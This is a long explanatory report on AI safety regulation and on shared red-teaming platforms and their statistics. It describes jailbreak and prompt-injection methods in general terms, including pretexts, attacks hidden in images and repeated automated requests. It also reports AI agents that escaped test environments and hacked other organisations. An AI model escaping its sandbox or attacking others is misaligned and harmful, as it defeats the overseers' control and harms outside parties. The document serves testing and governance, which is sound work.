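The European Commission can also demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market. It can test models too. Under *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. The Commission has adopted a separate regulation, 2026/1755, on how it uses these powers.

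So far, the European Commission has preferred to talk to AI providers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those fail. In October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

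Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may struggle to enforce testing during training, especially for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra that its developer decides not to release.

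### Three state laws

The US state laws rely much more on disclosure.

| Law | Duties to publish and report | Duties to test |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No prescribed tests, but the developer must follow its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No prescribed tests |
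| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to the other two | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must describe in their frameworks how they test for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe and how they use outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold far above the harm from an assistant revealing one customer's medical history.

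A developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published framework, which makes the tests it promises partly binding. But a company that promises rigorous tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises vague ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties.

In New York, fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, but an audit doesn't necessarily involve new attacks on the model.

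### Advice on misuse and security

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. Its seven objectives include measuring the risk of misuse, reducing it before release and monitoring the model afterwards. It focuses on the risk a model adds to what already exists. Most of the advice is for original developers, but firms that adapt a model can start from the developer's information, then manage the risks from their own changes and uses.

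The document is a second draft from January 2025, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for it that month. NIST has separate guidance on benchmarks, and its newer draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, covers only one kind of misuse test.

NIST's SP 800-218A, finished in July 2024, adapts the agency's general advice on secure software to AI models. It advises developers to check training data for poisoning and tampering before using it, to test models by methods such as red teaming, and to test again after retraining. The guide also covers finding, disclosing and fixing weaknesses in models after release.

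The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers more of a model's life, with 13 principles that run from design to disposal. ETSI built its standard on them. Under the code, developers test a model before releasing it, then help the firm that deploys the system test it again. Developers should treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. They should also check whether outsiders can use a model's answers to work out private details of its training data, which overlaps with the leak tests described earlier.

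This is probably the most useful of the documents for a firm like the broadband company, because it sets out duties for firms that adapt and deploy models. Neither the code nor the standard is legally binding in itself, but a customer can make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. A developer that could show its model was anonymous would therefore avoid many duties, such as having a legal basis for keeping the personal data and responding to deletion requests. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board when a model counts as anonymous, and the Board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

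Under the Board's test, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data through questions, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and they judge each model individually.

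A developer therefore can't call its model anonymous just because the weights contain no readable list of names. The developer needs evidence, which can include the use of differential privacy, the removal of personal details before training, and the results of membership inference and extraction tests. The Board doesn't set a maximum ε for differential privacy or a number of attack attempts that a model must withstand.

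The size of the dataset makes "insignificant" hard to prove. If a developer tests a million randomly chosen records and extracts none, it can be 95 per cent confident that the same attack would work on fewer than about three records in a million. If the dataset covers 100 million people, that attack could still extract the details of up to about 300 of them, and a better attack might extract more.

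The opinion also matters to firms that use someone else's model. If the model contains personal data, the Board expects these firms to make an appropriate check of whether the developer built it lawfully. Even if the model itself is anonymous, the GDPR still covers the customer files that an assistant reads and the conversations it stores.

The opinion is only an interpretation, but the GDPR itself is binding and applies to companies of any size. Article 32 requires organisations to have a process for regularly testing their security measures, as appropriate to the risk. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an assistant that hands over customer records because of a malicious ticket is clearly a security problem under it.

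### Smaller developers and firms that adapt models

The testing requirements in AI laws do not apply to most companies. The Safety and Security chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic risk duties. For general-purpose models not classed as posing systemic risk, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, none of which is a test for security flaws, leaks or misuse.

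Training compute is a convenient threshold because a company can calculate it before training starts, but NIST warns that compute has an uncertain relationship to a model's abilities and potential for misuse. A small model trained on specialist biology data could be more worrying than a larger general one, yet fall below every compute threshold in these laws.

The gap is wider for firms that adapt models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the broadband company's 300,000 tickets average 500 tokens each and the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, one pass through the tickets would use about 0.0015 per cent of the original compute. The company would need more than 20,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

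The amount of compute used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's safety. Hostile fine-tuning can remove refusals within a few dozen steps, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. The original developer can't test every customer's version, so the firm that fine-tuned the model is often the only one able to find these problems.

Other parts of the AI Act will eventually help, including duties for high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, and a customer service assistant probably won't count as high-risk. If the broadband company has customers in Ireland as well as Britain, it must tell them they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, and protect their data under the GDPR. No AI-specific rule described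 here requires the company to test whether its assistant will help someone break into a neighbour's network.

Barrett and colleagues sensibly suggest that each organisation take responsibility for the risks it has the information or ability to deal with, particularly where it is better placed than the others. The model's developer would test for dangerous abilities and pass on the results. The broadband company would test its own fine-tuning, database connection and safeguards. This is only advice, so a developer could refuse to share its results.

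### Should testing be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring tests by law is that the people who might be harmed have no say in how carefully a developer tests. A company that delays a release for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, whereas a law would apply to both. Voluntary commitments are also easy to change. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both revised their early rules on how much additional compute should trigger new tests.

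In 2025, CSET cited reviews that found hardly any leading developers had defined an acceptable level of risk. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. These reviews predate the Code and rely partly on what companies chose to publish, so they may understate how much testing developers do. Outsiders can't easily check this, which is an argument for compulsory reporting.

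One argument against requiring tests by law is that the tests are limited. NIST's draft guidance says that there are few ways to judge safeguards under real conditions and that a result on one task may not apply to another. A law that prescribed a particular set of attacks could do harm, because fixed attacks can make a model look much more secure than it is, as they did with GPT-5.5. If the model were legally certified on the basis of such a result, customers might trust it too much.

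Cost is another objection. Few start-ups could afford the laboratory and the hundreds of volunteers that a reliable uplift study can need. Qualified evaluators are also scarce enough that the EU's Code has an exception for companies that can't find any. Demanding testing requirements for every developer could leave only the largest ones in the market.

These are good arguments against prescribing one fixed test or making every firm run the most expensive studies, but they are much weaker against a general duty to test. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, so the standard can rise as attacks improve. Regulators will need enough expertise to recognise a poor evaluation. For a smaller firm, the duty could cover only what it has changed in the model or connected to it. The broadband company doesn't need a laboratory or a large team to repeat an attack 50 times and compare refusals before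 and after fine-tuning.

Nobody can yet say whether the EU's approach makes models safer. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the companies subject to them were already testing their models before the Act applied.

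## How does a shared testing platform work?

A company that wants to repeat an attack 50 times, and do so again after every update, needs software. It can write its own or use a shared testing platform, which combines common software, tests and records so that people can test many models in the same way. Several of the best-known platforms are free and open-source.

### The parts of a platform

Every test run needs a connection that sends prompts to the model and collects its replies. The platform can connect to the model on its own or to a finished application. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, for example, can operate an application through a web browser, as a customer would. Testers can then catch faults in the application's search tool or database that they would miss by testing only the model.

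A platform also has a library of tests. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* comes with more than 190 "probes", each designed to expose a particular weakness, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has over 200 ready-made evaluations. Attack generators add variety. Some encode, paraphrase or translate an existing prompt, while others use a language model to write each new message based on the target's last reply.

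A scorer decides whether each attempt succeeded. If the attacker's goal was to extract a made-up customer's phone number, the scorer only has to search the reply for that number. If the goal was to get harmful advice, scoring the reply takes judgment, and platforms often use another language model for this.

Agents need an isolated environment, or sandbox, because they run code and change files. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three kinds of isolation: limiting the agent's tools, keeping it from breaking into the host computer, and restricting its network access. The institute is also considering how to stop an agent from attacking Inspect from inside the sandbox. This worry is reasonable because isolation alone was not enough in OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face.

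Finally, the platform stores the prompts, replies, settings and scores. garak keeps a separate "hit log" of the attempts that succeeded, which engineers can use to see what to fix. An attacker could reuse those attempts, so a firm should limit who can read the log.

### Six platforms and their purposes

Dioptra began as a research test bed at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. A researcher can keep the same model and attack, change the defence, and see what difference it makes. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, the platform saves snapshots automatically so that other people can repeat an experiment. NIST expects developers, buyers and auditors to use it. Version 1.1.0 checks who its users are but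 doesn't yet control what each user may see.

AISI develops Inspect, a general framework for evaluating advanced models, with Meridian Labs. It can run a set of simple questions or an agent that spends many steps trying to break into a simulated computer. AISI has helped the US government's CAISI and the research groups METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxes.

Microsoft and NVIDIA designed their platforms to attack AI models. PyRIT grew out of scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote in 2022, and Help Net Security's *PyRIT* says it automates the duller parts of the work but doesn't replace human testers. PyRIT now includes a scanner for repeatable runs. NVIDIA's garak takes less expertise to start using, because by default it tries every active probe on the target and lists the failures.

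Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) intends Project Moonshot for companies that build applications on language models. The platform's first tests suit products that answer questions, and its result files can be used in a summary for compliance staff. The OECD's *Project Moonshot* names the AI Verify Foundation, an open-source community, as the developer.

The newest of the six, *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), is a research framework from the University of Oulu in Finland. Its design lets researchers add tests for new kinds of AI system. At publication it had one test, a set of 25 jailbreaks.

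These platforms change quickly. Lempinen and colleagues' comparison of tools describes garak as relying heavily on static attacks, but the current version also has adaptive ones. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed garak 0.17.1 and PyRIT 1.1.0, and both had newer versions by early December. Two scans a month apart may therefore use different attacks, so a firm should record which version it used for each scan.

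| Platform | Owner | Version | Security | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | NIST | 1.1.0 (May 2026) | The original focus | One of several qualities it is meant to help assess | Not a focus |
| Inspect | AISI, with Meridian Labs | 0.3.288 (November 2026) | Depends on the tests chosen | Not among its listed uses | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.2.1 (December 2026) | A main aim | Not named as an aim | Covered as "safety" |
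| garak | NVIDIA | 0.18.0 (December 2026) | Prompt injection and attacks on connected software | Some data leakage probes | Jailbreaks and harmful content |
| Moonshot | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation | General release | Adversarial prompts | Data disclosure | Undesirable content |
| AVISE | University of Oulu | 0.2.1 (April 2026) | No test yet | No test yet | 25 jailbreaks |

AVISE calls its jailbreaks a security test, but they count as misuse here because the attacker is the user.

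Privacy coverage is thin. Of the 26 groups of probes NVIDIA names as examples, four concern data leakage. One of these four tries to extract the system prompt, which usually contains a company's instructions rather than anyone's personal data. None of the overviews of the six platforms mentions canaries or membership inference.

This is partly because a platform that connects to a finished model can't add canaries to data the model has already trained on, and membership inference often needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. The tests for agents that share too much would fit these platforms better, because they need only a realistic task, some invented files and a list of details the agent shouldn't reveal. A firm that relies on a platform should still plan its canary tests separately, before training starts.

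### One run, from configuration to report

AVISE divides a run into four phases. In the first, it loads a configuration file containing the 25 jailbreaks and the run's settings. Each jailbreak is a conversation in which the attacker invents a respectable reason for asking. In one, the attacker poses as a teacher who wants to stop pupils from making a fake passport.

The settings can change the result. For example, a model that reaches its length limit before it answers can easily look safe. Lempinen and colleagues limited most models' replies to 768 tokens to save computing time, but they gave Qwen 3.5 ten times as many because it couldn't finish its reasoning within that limit.

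In the second phase, the platform sends the messages one at a time. A small language model can rewrite each message after the first to fit the target's last reply, which keeps the conversation on topic. In the third phase, another copy of the same model acts as the judge, marking each case as passed or failed based on the target's replies and giving a short reason.

The last phase produces the report, which contains the settings, the full conversations, the judge's decisions, the failure rate and a summary written by a language model. Qwen 3.5 failed two of the 25 cases, or 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 25 per cent. A sample report warns that 25 runs is fewer than the suggested 100 and advises people to review the results. Its automatic summary recommends content filters, more training and a list of banned topics. An engineer would learn more from the conversations,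 because those recommendations would suit almost any model.

### When a model marks the answers

Lempinen and colleagues checked the judge by reading the replies themselves. They had tested nine models on the 25 jailbreaks twice, once with rewritten messages and once with a fixed script, which made 225 conversations each time.

| | Rewritten messages | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks according to the judge | 113 (50.2%) | 60 (26.7%) |
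| Successful attacks according to the researchers | 108 (48.0%) | 19 (8.4%) |
| Successes the judge missed | 7 | 3 |
| Harmless answers the judge flagged | 12 | 44 |
| Share of answers the judge marked correctly | 92% | 79% |

The reported rate was nearly right with the rewritten messages, partly because the judge's two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out, but it was more than three times too high with the fixed script. Many of the fixed-script conversations had gone off topic, and the researchers had written the judge's instructions for the version with rewritten messages.

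A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it flags. Its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly clears. Together they determine the reported rate:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In the version with rewritten messages, the judge's sensitivity was 93.5 per cent and its specificity 89.7 per cent. A judge's false alarms distort the result more when the model being tested is safer. If a firm used an equally accurate judge on a much safer model, where only 1 per cent of attacks succeed, the reported success rate would be about 11 per cent, and more than nine in ten of the flagged answers would be harmless.

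Testers can correct for this if people mark a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using such a sample to estimate the sensitivity and specificity, then working backwards:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The paper also wants the confidence interval to include the uncertainty from both the test and the human-marked sample, which is often small.

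The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both sets of answers. If Lempinen and colleagues had measured their judge's error rates on the rewritten messages and used them to correct the fixed-script result, they would have got 19.7 per cent. This is closer than 26.7 per cent to the true figure of 8.4 per cent, but still more than twice as high.

The same problem affects comparisons between models, because a judge may misread one model's style more often than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest remaining bias can put two closely matched models in the wrong order. This happened in the AVISE results, where the judge counted two failures for Qwen 3.5 and three for Nemotron 3 Super, but the researchers counted three and two. With only 25 cases per model, a difference of one failure is weak evidence that either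 model is better.

Purpose-built judges have serious problems too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four such judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, although earlier studies had reported that they agreed closely with people.

The comparison was hard because it left out the easy refusals. To save money, the researchers had people label only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. But an attack success rate counts these flagged answers, and people considered only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, harmful. The four judges date from about 2024, and a newer model might do better, but a firm would have to check this on its own results.

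Some attacks make so many attempts that the judge eventually mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, which inflates their success rates. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps the answer a judge rates most likely to be harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts would produce about ten false successes per request, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

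Platforms differ in how they deal with this. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the project compares its automatic scorers with labelled answers. Not every scorer has been checked this way, and some of the labels come from other models, so a scorer could get credit for repeating those models' mistakes. In Inspect's standard scorer for checking facts, the model under test grades its own answers by default, so testers who care about the result should choose another grader.

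When software can check what happened, as in AgentDojo, it is better not to use the judge. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated attack tools, including PyRIT, on ten real agent applications. It counted an attack as successful only if the application's records confirmed it, regardless of what the tool or the agent reported. By this standard, the tools' success rates ranged from 21.0 to 25.4 per cent, and together they succeeded in 18 of the 46 attack scenarios.

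### A gate of 300 attempts

Suppose the broadband company will release its assistant only if hidden instructions in a ticket work less than 1 per cent of the time. Its testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which the chance would be exactly 5 per cent:

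upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99 per cent

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The attempts have to be independent. garak generates five replies to each prompt by default, so 60 prompts produce 300 results. If each prompt either always worked or always failed, the testers would have only 60 independent results, and the upper limit would be 4.9 per cent.

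The limit also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. If all 300 were variations on one trick, the result is almost no evidence of how the model would handle a different one. Adaptive attacks have beaten many models that resisted earlier attacks.

Scoring mistakes can also change the result. A judge with a specificity of 89.7 per cent would flag about 31 of the 300 attempts even if all of them had failed, so the assistant could never pass. People should read every flagged reply before it counts against the assistant. They should also read a random sample of the other replies, because a judge that misses successful attempts makes the limit too low.

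A gate this strict will sometimes stop a good product. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would fail about 26 per cent of the time. The company could allow one success, but it would then need 473 attempts to support the same 1 per cent limit. The company has to choose the rule before it sees the results.

The opposite danger is that engineers repeat the test until the assistant passes. An assistant with a true rate of 1 per cent has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing a single test. If the engineers make five trivial changes and test again after each, the chance that at least one of the five versions passes is about 22 per cent. A platform that keeps every run, including the failures, makes this easy to notice.

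### Comparing a new version with the old one

To compare two versions of a model fairly, testers run the same attacks on both with the same settings, number of attempts and judge. If the judge has changed since the last run, they can rescore the old version's stored replies with the new one.

Suppose three of 300 attacks worked on the old version and seven of 300 work on the new one. The success rate has more than doubled, from 1 to 2.3 per cent, but the rise may well be chance. If the versions were equally secure, each of the ten successes would be about as likely to fall on one as on the other, and ten coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. With ten times as many attacks and the same percentages, the split would be 70–30, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

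To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the testers would need about 2,300 attempts on each version. If they can't run that many, they can at least read the new successes. Seven copies of one known attack suggest a particular fault, even if the overall rise isn't statistically significant.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. Suppose a company compares two equally secure versions of a model on 190 probes and calls a difference significant if it would occur by chance no more than 5 per cent of the time. About ten probes will wrongly suggest that security has improved or worsened. The company should repeat those ten with new attempts before asking anyone to fix the model.

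garak can also compare a model with a set of other recent models. It reports how far the model's score is from their average, measured in standard deviations, and treats anything above +1 as much better than average. garak's *Calibration* acknowledges that a model can get an excellent relative score and still perform badly. If the other models resist an average of 40 per cent of attempts, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that resists 55 per cent scores +1.5. An attacker would still succeed 45 per cent of the time. A gate should therefore use the actual success rate.

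### Runs that start automatically

Software companies commonly use a development pipeline, a service that builds and tests a program whenever somebody changes it. They can add security, privacy and misuse tests for an AI assistant to this pipeline. They first have to store the assistant's system prompt, model version and tool permissions with the program's code, so that a change to any of them also triggers the tests.

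Suppose an engineer at the broadband company rewrites a sentence in the system prompt to make the assistant friendlier. The pipeline builds a separate copy of the assistant with invented customers. The platform runs the chosen tests on this copy and writes the results to a file, and a short program compares them with the gate. If the assistant fails, the pipeline blocks the change and sends the engineer the successful attacks.

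IMDA built Moonshot for this kind of use. A single command runs any combination of its tests, either when a firm deploys a new model or update, or on a schedule. Scheduled runs are useful because a provider may update a model on its own computers without changing anything in the firm's files. Other tools also fit into pipelines, including Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns. Microsoft (2025) has built PyRIT into its Foundry service, where customers can test models and agents before deploying them.

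Running every test after every change would be slow and expensive. If the broadband company has ten attacker goals and makes 300 attempts at each, it needs 3,000 conversations, which would cost £60 at 2p each. That is cheap before a release but wasteful after a small change such as a spelling correction. The company could run the regression tests after each change, a larger set every night and the full set before a release or a change of model. It should turn off any feature that reuses an earlier reply to the same prompt, because otherwise 20 repeats of a test may all return the same saved reply.

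The pipeline also has to detect when a test run didn't work. If the connection to the assistant breaks, 300 attempts produce no successes, and a badly designed gate will let the change through. Zhou and colleagues point out that a timeout or an undelivered attack doesn't show that an agent resisted. The company can guard against this by including ordinary questions that the assistant must answer correctly. It can also test the gate with a dummy target in garak that gives an empty reply to every prompt, which the gate should reject.

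## Do shared platforms do better than one-off evaluations?

No published study seems to have given a shared platform and a team of custom testers the same products and budget, then counted what each found. Existing studies address narrower questions, such as whether software breaks more models than human testers do. Their results favour platforms for comparing models and repeating tests, and one-off evaluations for finding new kinds of failure and testing a particular product.

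| What matters | Which does better? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Platforms, if the tests and scoring are identical | Measurements on several models |
| Cost of each further model | Probably platforms | Mostly opinion, with few published prices |
| Coverage | Platforms, for attacks people already know | One large study of volunteers and a comparison of four tools |
| Discovery of new failures | One-off evaluations | Individual cases from Microsoft |
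| Fit to a product | One-off evaluations | Individual cases and expert opinion |
| Independence | Neither | Opinion; it depends on who pays and who may publish |

The two approaches overlap, because the team running a one-off evaluation often uses a platform's software to send the attacks.

### Comparing models

When two red teams each test a different model in their own way, their results don't show which model is safer. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same test. MLCommons' AILuminate, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, half of them hidden from developers. It grades a model from "poor" to "excellent", based mainly on how often the model gives harmful answers compared with a set of reference models. These grades are useful to a buyer choosing a chatbot, but much less so to a firm whose agent can issue refunds, because the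 first version tested only replies to single messages.

Governments have tried to make their tests comparable by running them together. The international network of government AI institutes has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic judges both varied with the language and the type of harm, so a gap between two languages might partly reflect differences in the judge's reliability. A later exercise tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking, but its main aim was to learn how to run such tests, so its results are a poor basis for ranking models.

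Results from different platforms can be as hard to compare as those of different red teams. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four free tools on the same four models. These are the attack success rates each tool reported for its own jailbreaks:

| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
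| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

GPT-4o looked easy to jailbreak when scanned with garak but fairly safe when tested with PyRIT. The rankings were more consistent across tools than the rates. Llama 3 8B came first with three of the tools and was only two prompts behind GPT-4o with Giskard, and Command R came last with three. A rate from one tool therefore means little by itself, but a large gap between two models on the same tool may be informative.

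The tools also misjudged many answers. Brokman and colleagues marked more than 1,000 by hand and found that the error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37 per cent in the worst case, which involved garak. Some errors had trivial causes. One scorer treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even in a reply offering to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

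These were versions from late 2024, and both garak and PyRIT have changed a great deal since. Scoring is still a problem, as the errors of AVISE's judge show. But the four attack tools in the GreyZone tests had similar success rates when researchers ran them against the same applications and scored them the same way. Much of the disagreement in 2024 may therefore have come from differences in the tests and scoring.

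### What NIST asks for

In January 2026 NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmarks and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the main recommendations. Testers should write down what they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly or only through a proxy. The procedure should be comparable across models and resemble real use. Testers should also control the resources a model uses, since it can score higher simply by reasoning for longer, and think carefully before giving it internet access, because it might look up the answers. They should report the uncertainty in their results and claim no more than the test supports.

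The draft also encourages testers to consider publishing results for each test item, and to release transcripts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why an average isn't enough. One agent might fail the same ten of 100 tasks every time, while another fails a different ten on each run. Both score 90 per cent, but engineers can fix or block the first agent's known failures, whereas the second might fail any task. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models, and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

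Comparable tests don't always need identical prompts. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same scoring but allows different prompts when testers want to find the best each model can do. Testers could apply the same reasoning to adaptive attacks by giving every model the same attacker, number of attempts and scoring rule, but letting the attacker write different prompts for each model. This would be fairer than replaying a fixed set of attacks that happens to suit one model.

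NIST's second document, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. NIST's *New Report* separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The same distinction matters for attacks. Suppose testers run *n* attacks *k* times each. Let *W* be the average variance between repeats of the same attack, and *V* the variance between the true success rates of different attacks. In simplified form, the squared standard errors are:

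for these attacks only: W ÷ (n × k)

for similar attacks in general: (V + W ÷ k) ÷ n

Running each attack more times reduces the uncertainty from *W*, but only adding more attacks reduces the uncertainty from *V*. In a hypothetical test of 100 attacks, ten work every time on Model X, 15 work every time on Model Y, and the others never work. Model Y is certainly worse on this set, and repeating the attacks would not change either result. But if the 100 attacks are a random sample of those an attacker might try, the true success rate against Model X could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent. Even if all ten attacks that work on Model X also work on Model Y, the models differ on only five attacks. If each difference were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same one once in 16 tests, so this is weak evidence that Model Y is worse in general.

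NIST also demonstrates a method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. With data from 22 models, it gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods, though it relies on more assumptions. It can also identify questions that may be faulty, such as one that strong models fail and weak models pass.

These documents mainly concern tests of ability. The network's guide leaves out red teaming, and participants in CSET's workshop agreed that red teaming had no established best practices. CSET suggests always testing a version without safeguards alongside the protected one, to show how much the safeguards add. It also suggests measuring how far testers had to change a prompt to get past each version's safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), tries to set reporting principles for every kind of evaluation.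 Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced joint work with NIST on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests.

### Automated and manual attacks

Software can try far more attacks than a person. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website that challenges users to break protected language models. Users eventually solved a challenge 69.5 per cent of the time when they automated at least some of their attacks on it, compared with 47.6 per cent when they worked only by hand.

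In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a film database with a hidden table. A user's software made 613 failed requests. On the 614th, the chatbot listed what was in the table, while also saying that the request wasn't permitted. Few people would have typed that many requests themselves. In another challenge, someone working by hand extracted a secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle.

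The study is observational, so it can't show that automation caused the higher success rate. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write attack software may simply be better attackers. The researchers also had to infer who was using software from patterns such as the timing and number of requests. They recommend combining human creativity with automation, but users who mixed the two solved 63.1 per cent of their challenges, compared with 76.9 per cent for those who only automated. (The users who mixed methods may have been stuck on harder challenges.)

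The paper also describes 5.2 per cent inconsistently, sometimes as the share of users who used automation and sometimes as the share of attacks that involved it. The figure matches the share of user-challenge pairs, 347 out of about 6,600. The reported average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right, because the 868 automated sessions would then contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that developed Crucible.

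In Nasr and colleagues' competition, described earlier, the participants together, by contrast, beat the automated search. The two results are compatible, since one person with software may well beat one person without it and still lose to a large group. Neither result shows whether platforms do better than one-off evaluations, because a team running a one-off evaluation can automate its attacks too.

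Automation also doesn't guarantee variety. *Attack Atlas* (2024) warns that automated methods tend to produce similar attacks, or attacks that drift away from their goal, and that the results depend on which model the attacks were developed against. It says that covering every possible attack is impractical and advises testers to focus on the most likely and most harmful ones.

### The cost of testing one more model

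*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes automated attacks as a cheaper alternative to panels of human testers. This is plausible, but few price comparisons have been published, so the size of the saving is mostly guesswork.

Suppose a custom evaluation costs £20,000 per model, while a platform costs £30,000 to set up and £1,000 per model to run and check. Testing ten models would cost £200,000 with custom evaluations and £40,000 with the platform. But this assumes the platform uses the same attacks on every model. If adapting the attacks cost £10,000 per model, the platform's total would rise to £140,000.

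Automated attackers could bring that cost down again, though they need a lot of computing. Google DeepMind's group of agents made as many as 32,000 attempts per model. A platform therefore saves the most on regression tests, which are supposed to stay the same.

### New failures and unusual products

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming is not benchmarking because a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. When models became more persuasive, for example, Microsoft's red team had to work out how a criminal might use this ability before anyone could write a standard test for it.

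They also describe a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the same kind of request was written on an image. A platform with only text prompts would have given this model a good score. Now that testers know about the weakness, a platform can check every new model for it with little effort.

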